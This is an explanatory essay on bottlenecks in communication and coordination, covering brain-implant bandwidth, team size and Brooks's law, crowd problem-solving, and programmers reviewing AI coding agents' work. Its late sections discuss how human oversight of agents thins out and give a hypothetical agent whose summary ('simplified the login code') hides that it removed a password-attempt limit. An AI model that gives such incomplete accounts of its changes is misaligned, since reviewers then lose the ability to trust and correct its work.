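Part of the disagreement comes from the word "bandwidth", which can refer to three quantities. Jiang separates the signals an implant can record, the brain states a computer can distinguish in those signals, and the expressions a user confirms as their own.

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. If it samples each one 20,000 times a second at 10 bits a sample, it records about 200 million bits per second, while a person using it to speak expresses about six bits per second.

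*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second in sheep for the implant made by Paradromics, compared with about 10 for electrodes on the brain's surface and 1 for devices inside a blood vessel. Researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep and used activity in the hearing area of the brain to work out which tones they had heard, according to Paradromics' *Think Fast*. The rate is the mutual information between the real tones and the decoded ones. This is a good test of how well the device reads the brain, and the delay was only 56 milliseconds, but the sheep were not choosing or saying anything.

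Recording more signals soon stops helping. Suppose a user picks one of eight commands twice a second, which is 6 bits per second, the same rate as the button-presser at the panel of lamps. Suppose also that the decoder gets half the commands right with 10 electrodes, 90% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. If errors fall equally on the other seven commands, the throughput is 1.2, 4.5 and 5.8 bits per second. Going from 1,000 electrodes to a million can then add only 0.2 bits per second, because the user's choices still carry only 6.

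Arbaugh's record is a real example of this. Only about 15% of his electrodes were working when he set it, because many of the threads that carry them had slipped out of place. Neuralink had since improved the software, which more than made up for the lost signals.

Interfaces that read the brain through the scalp are at the other end of the curve. In one common type, the user watches a grid of flashing letters and the computer looks for the brain's response to the letter they want. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* (Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with recordings from 78 people. Language models that suggested whole words made typing up to 45% faster when the system was trained on the person using it. The best models came within 5% of a perfect predictor, so better signals from the brain would now help more than better predictions.

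A brain implant may also decode something the person does not intend to express, such as a word they prepare and then reject or a movement they cancel. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoded sentences that four people imagined saying, which is less tiring than trying to speak. They could also detect some of the participants' private inner speech while the participants counted or remembered a sequence. Attempted and imagined speech produced similar brain activity, but one component distinguished them, and the researchers used such differences to keep private speech out of the output. They also tested an imagined password that switches the decoder on.

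A device could draft whole sentences from half-formed thoughts, but the user would have to read each draft to check it. People read an average of 238 words a minute, so if every draft were correct, the user could communicate about one and a half times as fast as by speaking. Prediction may therefore make communication faster, but by far less than a thousandfold.

### Why a patient may need more than ten bits

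In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle defends implants with high data rates. He heads Paradromics, which markets itself on those rates, but he accepts that behaviour runs at no more than about 50 bits per second. He argues first that an implant may need to record millions of bits to find the few that matter, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate that carries only a few dozen bits.

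His other points are about what people want from their bodies. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each choice conveys one bit of information. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but most of the fun is in the throwing, which requires continuous feedback from the eyes, muscles and skin.

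Zheng and Meister, by contrast, recommend using language wherever possible. Most paralysed people can speak, so they could direct a robot with a few spoken commands, without surgery, and a computer could describe a scene to a blind person. They point out that people who received the older retinal implants remained legally blind. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported better results with a newer implant. After a year with it, 26 of 32 people with advanced macular degeneration could read noticeably smaller letters, helped by a camera that magnified the image. Angle argues that even a perfect description would not let a blind person see their children's faces again.

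These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they only weakly support Musk's case, because a healthy person's eyes and hands already carry sensory and motor data at high rates.

### Whether thought runs faster than speech

Musk's case would be much stronger if people thought far faster than they can speak or type. Jiang leaves open whether they do, because every measurement of human throughput so far comes from people using their bodies.

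An experiment from 1990 suggests that people think much faster than they speak. The psychologist Rodney Korba had people solve verbal problems silently and then put what they had thought into full sentences. He estimated that their inner speech ran at the equivalent of about 4,000 words a minute, which would be more than 300 bits per second. But people may have added much of that wording afterwards, and a thought that takes thirty words to explain may have been a single choice among familiar ideas.

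Jiang doubts that thought could be hundreds or thousands of times faster than the body. Mammals' brains range several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms have similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that all mammals have similar muscle proteins, so their brains have to send commands at a similar pace. This makes such a large gap unlikely, but it doesn't rule out thought that is five times as fast as speech.

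### Whether implants could keep people level with AI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered brain implants unlikely to produce greatly superhuman minds. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists his reasons. Surgery carries serious health risks, eyes, ears and hands are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. People also could not simply download each other's knowledge, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

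Skills would be even harder to transfer. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner, whose hands, muscles and sense of touch would be different. An implant might speed up practice by giving better feedback, but the beginner would still need to practise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reach a similar conclusion in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They note that screens already put information into the brain in a form it can use, so an implant would have to do better than a screen. They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Such horses may be possible in principle, but the car would arrive long before them. And if an implant let someone run ten computers at once, an AI could run a million. Yudkowsky and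 Soares still support making people smarter, in the hope that smarter people would find a way out of the danger.

Their argument is partly about timing, so it would hold even if implants eventually worked as well as Musk hopes. The neurologist Mijail Serruya, who worked on early implants, instead denies that the channel limits thought. Writing as mdserruya in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, he points out that bonobos have much the same eyes, ears and hands as people. Their brains are structured differently, and a bonobo with a perfect implant would still have a bonobo's brain. He thinks real augmentation would need additional brain-like circuitry that developed alongside a person's own.

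The comparison shows that a good channel isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a better one would be useless to a human brain. Deaf children who grow up without sign language often have lasting difficulties with language, so a missing channel can hold a mind back. But people who can already speak and type have little left to gain. The analyst who took four minutes over each exchange with her computer might have spent 15 seconds of that time typing. An implant that sent her commands instantly would make her about 7% faster.

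Much the same applies to giving instructions to an AI. In *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, Губайловский describes a Neuralink patient who used his implant to call up the AI agent Grok and give it a task. For someone who can't speak, this greatly increases independence. At 75 words a minute, a 20-word instruction takes 16 seconds, while an able-bodied person could say it in less than eight. If the agent then works for an hour, even an instant link would save only those few seconds.

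## Large teams and the cost of coordination

An organisation that can't make its people think faster can hire more of them. IBM did this in the 1960s for OS/360, the operating system for its new System/360 computers. At the peak more than 1,000 people worked on it, including programmers, writers, clerks and managers, and it took about 5,000 person-years. The system was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate.

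Frederick Brooks managed IBM's OS/360 project in 1964 and 1965, then left the company and tried to work out why the project had gone so badly. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) stated what is now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." According to Wikipedia's article on the book, he had himself added people to OS/360 when it was running late.

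### Why extra people can delay a project

Managers often measure a job in person-months, which assumes that twelve people can do in one month what one person does in twelve. Brooks accepted that assumption for reaping wheat, where workers don't need to talk to each other. In programming, some steps have to wait for others. A programmer can't test a correction before finding the error, so debugging limits how much a larger team can speed up the work, much as the serial part of a program limits a computer's speedup in Amdahl's law. New people also need training, which takes time from those who already know the project.

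In Brooks's example, three programmers have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. If the estimate for the rest was right, 9 person-months of work remain, so the manager adds two people to finish on time. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the team completes only 2 person-months of work that month. The five people then have one month to do the remaining 7 person-months of work.

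On those figures they would finish 4.4 months after the start, while the original three would have needed five months. Brooks nevertheless says the job will be as late as if nobody had joined, because the team has to divide the work again, loses some of what it had finished and needs longer for testing. For that to be true, these problems must add another 3 person-months of work. Brooks does not measure them, and he admits his law is an outrageous oversimplification. The example is a good argument that late additions help less than managers expect, but a weaker argument that they always do harm.

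He also argues that if everyone's work affects everyone else's, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who need to talk. The last column below is based on the assumption that each pair needs ten minutes a week.

| People | Pairs | Talking time per person per week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 40 min |
| 50 | 1,225 | 8 h 10 min |
| 500 | 124,750 | 83 h 10 min |

In the team of 500, each person would need more than two working weeks of conversation every week. A person can follow only one conversation at a time, so faster telephones would not help.

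### A formula for the best team size

Computers that share work have a similar problem. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, developed a formula for it in the 1990s, which *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives as:

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

C(N) is the output of N processors relative to that of one. α measures the delay from waiting for something that only one processor can use at a time. β measures the delay from keeping copies of the same data consistent, a delay that grows with the number of pairs of processors. In a team, α might represent waiting for a manager to decide, and β telling colleagues about changes that affect their work. If β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and C(N) levels off at 1/α.

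With β above zero, output reaches a peak and then falls. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N leaves two terms that depend on team size: (1 − α)/N, which shrinks as the team grows, and βN, which increases. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so output peaks at:

N* = √((1 − α)/β)

Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.001. The peak is then at √950, or about 31 people.

| People | Output if β = 0 | Output if β = 0.001 |
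|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 19.3 | 1.8 |

A hundred people would produce slightly less than ten, and 500 less than two. A coordination loss of a thousandth per pair hardly matters in a small team, so a manager who has only run small teams might not notice it.

These values are invented. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, calls the pairwise term "analogous" to Brooks's law, and the formula is only an analogy for a group of people until someone fits it to measurements of their work. Under the formula, N people can never produce more than N times as much as one person, so it can't describe a team whose members make each other more productive.

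### Lost effort and corrected mistakes

People in groups may also produce less because they don't try as hard. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, reported in 1913 that each person contributes less as a group grows. In his best-known figures, each person in a group of eight did about half as much as a person working alone.

In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated the effects of reduced effort and poor coordination by asking people to shout as loudly as they could. The participants wore blindfolds and headphones, so they could not tell whether others were shouting with them. People who wrongly believed they were in a group of six made 74% as much noise as when they knew they were alone. In real groups of six, each person's share of the noise was 36% of what they made alone. Much of the loss therefore came from imperfect timing and from sounds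 interfering with each other, even though shouting together needs hardly any planning.

A harder task gave groups more chance to benefit from working together. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned online workers to 47 teams of one to 32 people. Each team had an hour to map the damage described in 1,567 Twitter messages about a typhoon in the Philippines. Team members shared a map and could open chat rooms, but nobody told them how to divide the work. Their pay depended partly on the team's score, which ranged from 0 to 1 and fell when they missed events or got them wrong.

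People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. They also shifted towards easier work, deleting irrelevant messages instead of deciding what had been damaged and where. Many complained afterwards that there were too many people to coordinate. Larger teams still scored higher, and the largest did about as well as the volunteers who had mapped the real disaster over twelve hours.

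Mao and colleagues then pooled the reports of people who had worked alone, to see what the same number of people would have achieved without contact. For small groups, the pooled reports scored higher than the real teams, but with 16 people or more, the real teams averaged 0.535 and the pooled reports 0.348. Together, the people working alone had found more of the real events, but nobody had corrected their mistakes, which accumulated as more reports were added.

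That comparison somewhat favors the teams. An editor who kept only events that several people had reported might have removed many of the errors with little effort. There were also only four teams of 16 and four of 32, all made up of strangers who worked together for an hour.

### Measurements from software projects

Software projects keep a record of every change, so researchers can compare teams over years. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) examined 201 open-source projects with up to about 1,700 developers, using eight measures of output, including the number of changes and the amount of code altered. Among teams whose developers worked with similar numbers of colleagues and edited others' code equally often, doubling team size was associated with 22 to 30% less output per person.

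A doubled team would therefore still produce 40 to 56% more in total. The loss per person is large, but smaller than Brooks's law implies, since that law says the work as a whole gets slower. Team size alone explained at most 11% of the variance between projects. People tended to produce less in teams where they more often changed code that somebody else had written, perhaps because they had to understand it first.

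Other researchers, led by Didier Sornette, have found that larger open-source teams produce more per person, while a study led by Ingo Scholtes found that they produce less. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested whether the choice of projects explained the difference, as each side had suggested, by applying each study's method to the other's projects. Sornette's method still found rising output per person in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, and Scholtes's method found falling output per person in 130 of Sornette's 159.

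Sornette's method discarded results close to zero, which inflated the average. Scholtes's method included the first days of each project, when a few developers often upload code they wrote earlier and so appear extraordinarily productive. Correcting both flaws and using all the projects halved the disagreement.

Gote and colleagues' result has held up better. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated their main analysis on ten projects, using four programs to extract the data, and larger teams had lower output per person every time. Still, all these studies count changes to code without measuring whether anyone needed them, and none randomly chose which late projects got more people.

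### Why science needs teams anyway

A small group of excellent programmers spends less time on coordination but may still be too slow to build a large system. Brooks estimated how long such a group would have taken to build OS/360. He imagined ten people, each seven times as productive as an average programmer, and assumed that having fewer colleagues to talk to would make them another seven times as productive. They would still have needed about ten years, and the system might have been obsolete before they finished.

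In science, one person may not know enough to do the work. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, which he called the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, and specialists need colleagues who know the rest. Jones found that American inventors were increasingly older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

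One person reading at the average pace for non-fiction would need about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years, to read a field of 10,000 papers of 8,000 words each. Ten people could share the reading and finish in under four months, but none of them would know what all the papers contained. If a discovery depended on combining two papers read by different people, those two people might have to talk to each other to make it.

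Researchers disagree about whether large teams produce a different kind of science. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported that small teams tend to disrupt a field, while large teams tend to develop existing ideas. They drew on 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). On their index, a paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it was based on.

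Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, object that large teams list more references. With a longer list, a later paper that cites the team's paper is more likely to cite one of its references too, which lowers the disruption score regardless of what the team's paper achieved. When they removed references at random until teams of all sizes had lists of similar length, larger teams scored as more disruptive. A new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time gave the same result. They also found that Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades.

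Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, showing that the new index rates almost every important paper as disruptive. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index had classed as developing earlier work, the new one classed 106 as disruptive. One of these used sodium to repeat a famous experiment on ultracold rubidium, which extended the earlier discovery rather than replacing it. Among papers with the same number of references, those by several authors were still more likely to be strongly developmental.

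The reply is convincing about the new index, but it doesn't explain away the reversal that Huang and Xie found with the old one. Neither side counts the hours a team spent, so settling their dispute would not show whether six people achieve more together than apart.

### How organisations avoid most conversations

Nobody in a company of 500 talks to everyone else every week. Suppose the company splits into 50 teams of ten, and one person from each team deals with the other teams. There are 45 pairs inside each team and 1,225 pairs of representatives, so 3,475 pairs of people talk to each other, compared with 124,750 if everyone talked to everyone.

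This works only if the teams' tasks are nearly independent. Engineers try to make them so by dividing a product into modules with narrow interfaces, so each part reveals only what the others need. A billing program might provide only the amount a customer owes, and its programmers could then change how it calculates that amount without telling anyone. The sailor with the telescope on the ship's bridge likewise passed on only a bearing. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas advised programmers to draw module boundaries around decisions that were likely to change, so that most changes would affect only one module.

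In Gunther's formula, narrower interfaces would lower β. Cutting β to a quarter of its value in the earlier example doubles the best team size to about 62, but raises peak output only from 9.0 to 12.4, because people still have to wait for shared decisions. Interfaces also take work to define and test. Brooks estimated that a program built to fit into a larger system costs at least three times as much as one that runs alone. If the teams discover halfway through that a boundary is in the wrong place, they still need all the conversations the interface was meant to avoid.

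Brooks also favoured a proposal by Harlan Mills, a colleague at IBM, to organise programmers like surgical teams. One chief programmer designs and writes the program. A deputy discusses the design with the chief, and others handle testing, tools, records and administration. If twenty such teams of ten build a system together, only the twenty chiefs have to agree on its design, so there are 190 pairs of people to coordinate instead of the 19,900 among all 200. But each chief can become a bottleneck for the other nine people on the team.

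Hierarchy reduces the links further, because each person reports to one manager. With eight people under each manager, 500 people fit into a tree with three levels below the top. A question from one branch to another may have to pass through five managers, and if each takes a day, it arrives the following week. Each manager also has to condense reports from eight people into something the next manager has time to read, and may leave out an important detail.

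Standards and prices let people coordinate without knowing each other. A factory can order bolts from a stranger because both use the same thread. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin in 1945: if a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and thousands of buyers use less of it without needing to know why. The price replaces many conversations, but it doesn't reflect harm that nobody pays for, such as a polluted river.

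Written records save the writer from repeating the same explanation, and they remain after people leave. But reading them still takes each person time. If all 500 people read a 5,000-word plan at the average pace, the reading takes a total of 175 hours.

### Problems that crowds worked on together

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help him find a new proof of a theorem about patterns in high-dimensional grids by posting ideas on his blog, even small and half-formed ones. Michael Nielsen reports in his book *Reinventing Discovery* that 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments in 37 days, and by then Gowers thought they had probably succeeded. The project, called Polymath, later published its proof.

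A comment in Polymath could be useful on its own, and the blog kept a record that everyone could search. But the comments came to about 170,000 words, which would take 12 hours to read even at the pace for ordinary prose. A few leading mathematicians did much of the work. A thousand participants writing at the same rate would have produced more than anyone could follow.

Chess allows only one move at a time, so a crowd needs some way to choose. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. Most of them were far weaker players than he was, but he found the game exceptionally hard and took 62 moves and four months to win. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old expert who advised the crowd, collected the best analysis from its discussions and recommended moves, which voters usually followed. Thousands of people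 could examine different lines of play at once, but the crowd played well largely because Krush and her helpers sorted through the results.

### Ten minutes each

Both crowds relied on people who followed the problem for weeks. Ought, a research organisation, tested whether people who couldn't do that could still solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces, each of which makes sense on its own. The idea came from AI safety research, where some proposals would build a powerful system out of many short steps that each imitate a person.

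*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. A programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone new to the puzzle. One puzzle of this type is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of smaller whole numbers. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four.

One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each puzzle. The volunteers worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so they probably did much worse than individuals would have. The exact difference is unknown, because Ought did not compare them with people working alone and the volunteers spread their time unevenly. Only 25 of the puzzles had more than five people working on them.

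Forty-one people worked on one puzzle in successive ten-minute turns, for nearly seven hours in total. They made real progress but failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. Finding the mistake required understanding both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. One volunteer recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. If those pages held 4,000 words, reading them at an average pace would take 17 minutes.

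The same volunteer made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Writing the test took ten minutes and required no knowledge of the full puzzle. Nobody could prepare a job like this for finding a mistake without already knowing roughly where the mistake was.

The experiment is a harsh test of splitting up thinking among people. The players were inexperienced and might have learned to write better notes with practice. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) explains that the software enforced the time limit but did not make anyone divide the problem, so many players continued where the last one had stopped. Ought later tried a design in which people split a question into a tree of smaller questions and each person saw only one of them.

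Some players began marking notes that later readers could skip, and at least one group wrote a plan to set aside whole turns for tidying up. A group that used every third ten-minute turn to tidy up would spend a third of its time helping the next person understand the rest of the work.

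## Programmers who direct and review AI agents

Ought's volunteers made the most progress when someone had left them a small, self-contained job. Programmers now give such jobs, and much larger ones, to AI agents, which work in many steps, searching files, editing code and running it. People still have to decide what the agents should do and whether to accept the results. Software projects record every change, so they provide unusually good evidence of what happens when a tool produces work faster than its users can check it.

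### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got into the shared code. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues can review before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

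In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, and the company labelled about 90% of those requests as AI-written. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Across the company, requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times.

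| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of requests also grew a lot. The number of requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that received a written comment rose about 1.7 times, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

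The share of requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Developers were busier than usual after AI-written changes, but with new features as much as with repairs. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and fewer people were looking. Neither measure would detect code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

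The study has stronger evidence about output than about attention. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. Its preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, though some other methods gave lower estimates, and developers chose when to start. The study reports the decline in human review only as a company-wide trend, with no comparison group. It also compared AI-written requests with others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, but took about 20% longer to go from that review to a final decision. Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some requests, so part of the decline in human review resulted from company policy.

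People also still had enough hours to review the code. By April 2026 the average developer was changing about 12,500 lines a month, up from about 5,200. If a careful reviewer gets through 400 lines an hour, checking one developer's work would take 31 hours a month instead of 13. The company could have spent about a fifth of everyone's working time on review, but that would have left less time for new work.

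### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined what happened to the extra code. They used public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier.

Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by 30%. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article by Eastwood from MIT's business school, reports that the researchers attribute the gap to human processes that have not changed.

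In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with new effort. If the earlier output grows A times and the effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of:

G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output it receives, and ρ measures how easily more of that output can make up for missing effort. With ρ = −1, the formula is Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues found that θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3 best fit the autocomplete results, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for effort. If code grew without limit, the output of the next stage, finished files, would grow by only 59%. After four more stages, the gain would shrink to 9.5% more releases.

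For autocomplete, the model gives a 9.1% increase in releases, close to the measured 10.2%. This is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose its two parameters to fit these data. For agents that work alongside a developer, the same parameters give 9.4%, but releases rose by 20%. These agents also help with later stages, so the bottleneck may move as they improve.

Demirer and colleagues inferred a human bottleneck from the way the gains shrank, without measuring anyone's attention. A shortage of anything else at the later stages would have the same effect. Testing on real devices and getting approval from managers both take time, for example. A team that releases a new version every month can put three times as much into each version without releasing more often. The study covers only public projects and about 30 weeks after each adoption, which may be too short for some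 software to reach its users.

Demand is another possible limit. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have time to find the good ones. Developers who expect few users have less reason to finish a project.

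Reviewers' time also seems to limit what AI agents can add. Scientific American notes that some open-source projects now receive more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their core developers' time. A trial that randomly gave some teams extra reviewers would show how much of the delay comes from review.

### Whether developers save time

Early AI tools did not always save time even on a single task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers from February to June 2025 (METR, 2026). The developers chose tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, according to Fortune.

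That result is out of date because the tools have changed a lot. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger. Between 30 and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and other developers refused to take part. Some could not say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

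AI can also speed up work more than it increases the work's value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically estimated that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, someone may use AI to build, in minutes, an elaborate chart that would not have been worth a day's work. Even the lower figures may be too high, since the developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points.

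### How many agents one person can keep busy

Robotics researchers have a measure for what happens when a person works with several machines at once. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can keep usefully busy. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, linked it to the time a robot can work without attention (NT) and the time a person spends on each intervention (IT). In its simplest form:

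fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a coding agent works for 30 minutes and a programmer needs 5 minutes to review the result and give it a new task, the programmer can keep 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents busy. The added 1 is the agent the programmer is dealing with at that moment.

| Agent's run | Review | Fan-out | Hours of agents' work reviewed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 5 min | 7 | 6 |
| 2 h | 5 min | 25 | 24 |
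| 2 h | 20 min | 7 | 6 |
| 2 h | 40 min | 4 | 3 |

Longer agent runs help a great deal if each review still takes five minutes. But an agent that works four times as long may produce four times as much code, and if that code takes four times as long to review, the programmer gains nothing. Review could take even longer if the changes affect one another.

A high fan-out may only mean that the agents are slow. If they did the same work three times as fast, in 10 minutes, fan-out would fall from 7 to 3, but the programmer would still review 12 results an hour.

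The formula also assumes that each agent finishes just as the programmer becomes free. If run and review times vary randomly around averages of 30 and 5 minutes, then by standard queueing theory a programmer with seven agents will finish about 9.8 reviews an hour instead of 12, and agents will wait about 8 minutes for each review. If the programmer also needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the formula's limit is only five agents.

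Lack of trust further lowers the number of agents a programmer can manage. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can, and found that the usual models overestimate fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle. A programmer who spends five minutes checking an agent after every ten minutes of its work can handle three agents, even if each could have worked safely alone for 30 minutes.

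Measured figures for programmers are much lower than seven. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. Not counting helpers that the agents started, one person averaged 2.32 agents at a time and the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. The person with the most agents also had the largest estimated time saving, but may have had more work that suited agents. Seven people at one organisation cannot represent programmers in general, and agents can now work for longer than they could in January.

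A programmer can raise fan-out by spending less time on each intervention, and the quickest way to do that is to approve results without reading them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. The rise in silent approvals that He and colleagues found is consistent with this, although a reviewer may also read a change carefully and have no comments.

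In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who had problems with agents more often tended to be less convinced that the agents were worth their cost. This held for 11 of the 12 kinds of problem. Only one of the ten supervision tasks showed a similar link, so people may put up with a lot of supervising if the results are good. About a quarter of the developers said agents made coding more enjoyable but their work less satisfying.

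Some developers try to reduce review by doing more work beforehand. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they describe limiting what an agent may do, banning particular code libraries and drafting a plan with the agent. Ten minutes of planning is worthwhile if it saves half an hour of review, but no plan settles every detail. One developer complained that an agent would make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make a different one.

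### What people stop seeing

The other ways to reduce review let people read something shorter than the code, so each leaves something out of view.

A programmer who relies on automated tests no longer sees how the program behaves in cases nobody thought to test. If the agent writes both the program and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into each. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders of £50 or more, but the agent takes this to mean more than £50. Its tests will then pass when an order of exactly £50 gets no discount.

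A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. The programmer reads a formal statement of what the program should do, and a proof checker confirms that the program does it. The programmer no longer sees how the program works, or anything the statement leaves out. For example, a program meant to sort a list could satisfy the statement "the output is in ascending order" by always returning an empty list, so the statement also has to require that the output contain every item from the input. People can write such statements for sorting or encryption, but they can hardly write one for whether a checkout page is easy to use.

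Summaries save the most reading, but a programmer can't tell from a summary what it leaves out. An agent might describe a change as "simplified the login code" without mentioning that the change also removed the limit on password attempts.

Developers hand review over to other agents more often than any other part of supervision, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026). Some use models from several companies, because each model misses different problems. Others ask for separate reviews of security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a reviewer told to check everything tends to give generic advice.

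Using several AI reviewers helps only if they miss different faults. Three reviewers that each miss 20% of faults together miss 0.8% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same faults. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 scientists. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. But 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. If code review is similar, AI reviewers are more useful alongside people than as replacements for them.

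People can also review a random sample of changes carefully and leave the rest. Suppose agents make 300 changes in a month and a programmer reads 30 of them. If 30 of the 300 are faulty, the sample will almost certainly include at least one. If only three are faulty, the chance is 27%. Sampling is therefore a good way to notice that agents' work is getting worse, but it can easily miss a rare mistake that could empty customers' accounts. A team could have people read every change to the payment code and sample the rest. If the sample turns up faults that the tests and AI reviewers missed, the team will know to rely on those checks less.

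## Serial bottlenecks in language-model agents that use tools

A programmer finds that a shop's discount leaves out orders of exactly £50 and asks an AI agent to fix it. Until the agent reports back, human reading speed doesn't slow it down, but it still works through the job one step at a time.

### The agent loop

The agent is a language model plus a program, called a harness, that runs tools for it. The harness gives the model the request and any earlier text from the session. The model generates a short text that ends in a tool call, here a search of the code for "discount". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before choosing the next call. Changing a few characters might take seven trips round this loop: the model searches the code, opens a file, changes "more than 50" to "50 or more", runs the tests, corrects one that still expects the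 old rule, runs the tests again and reports that the job is done.

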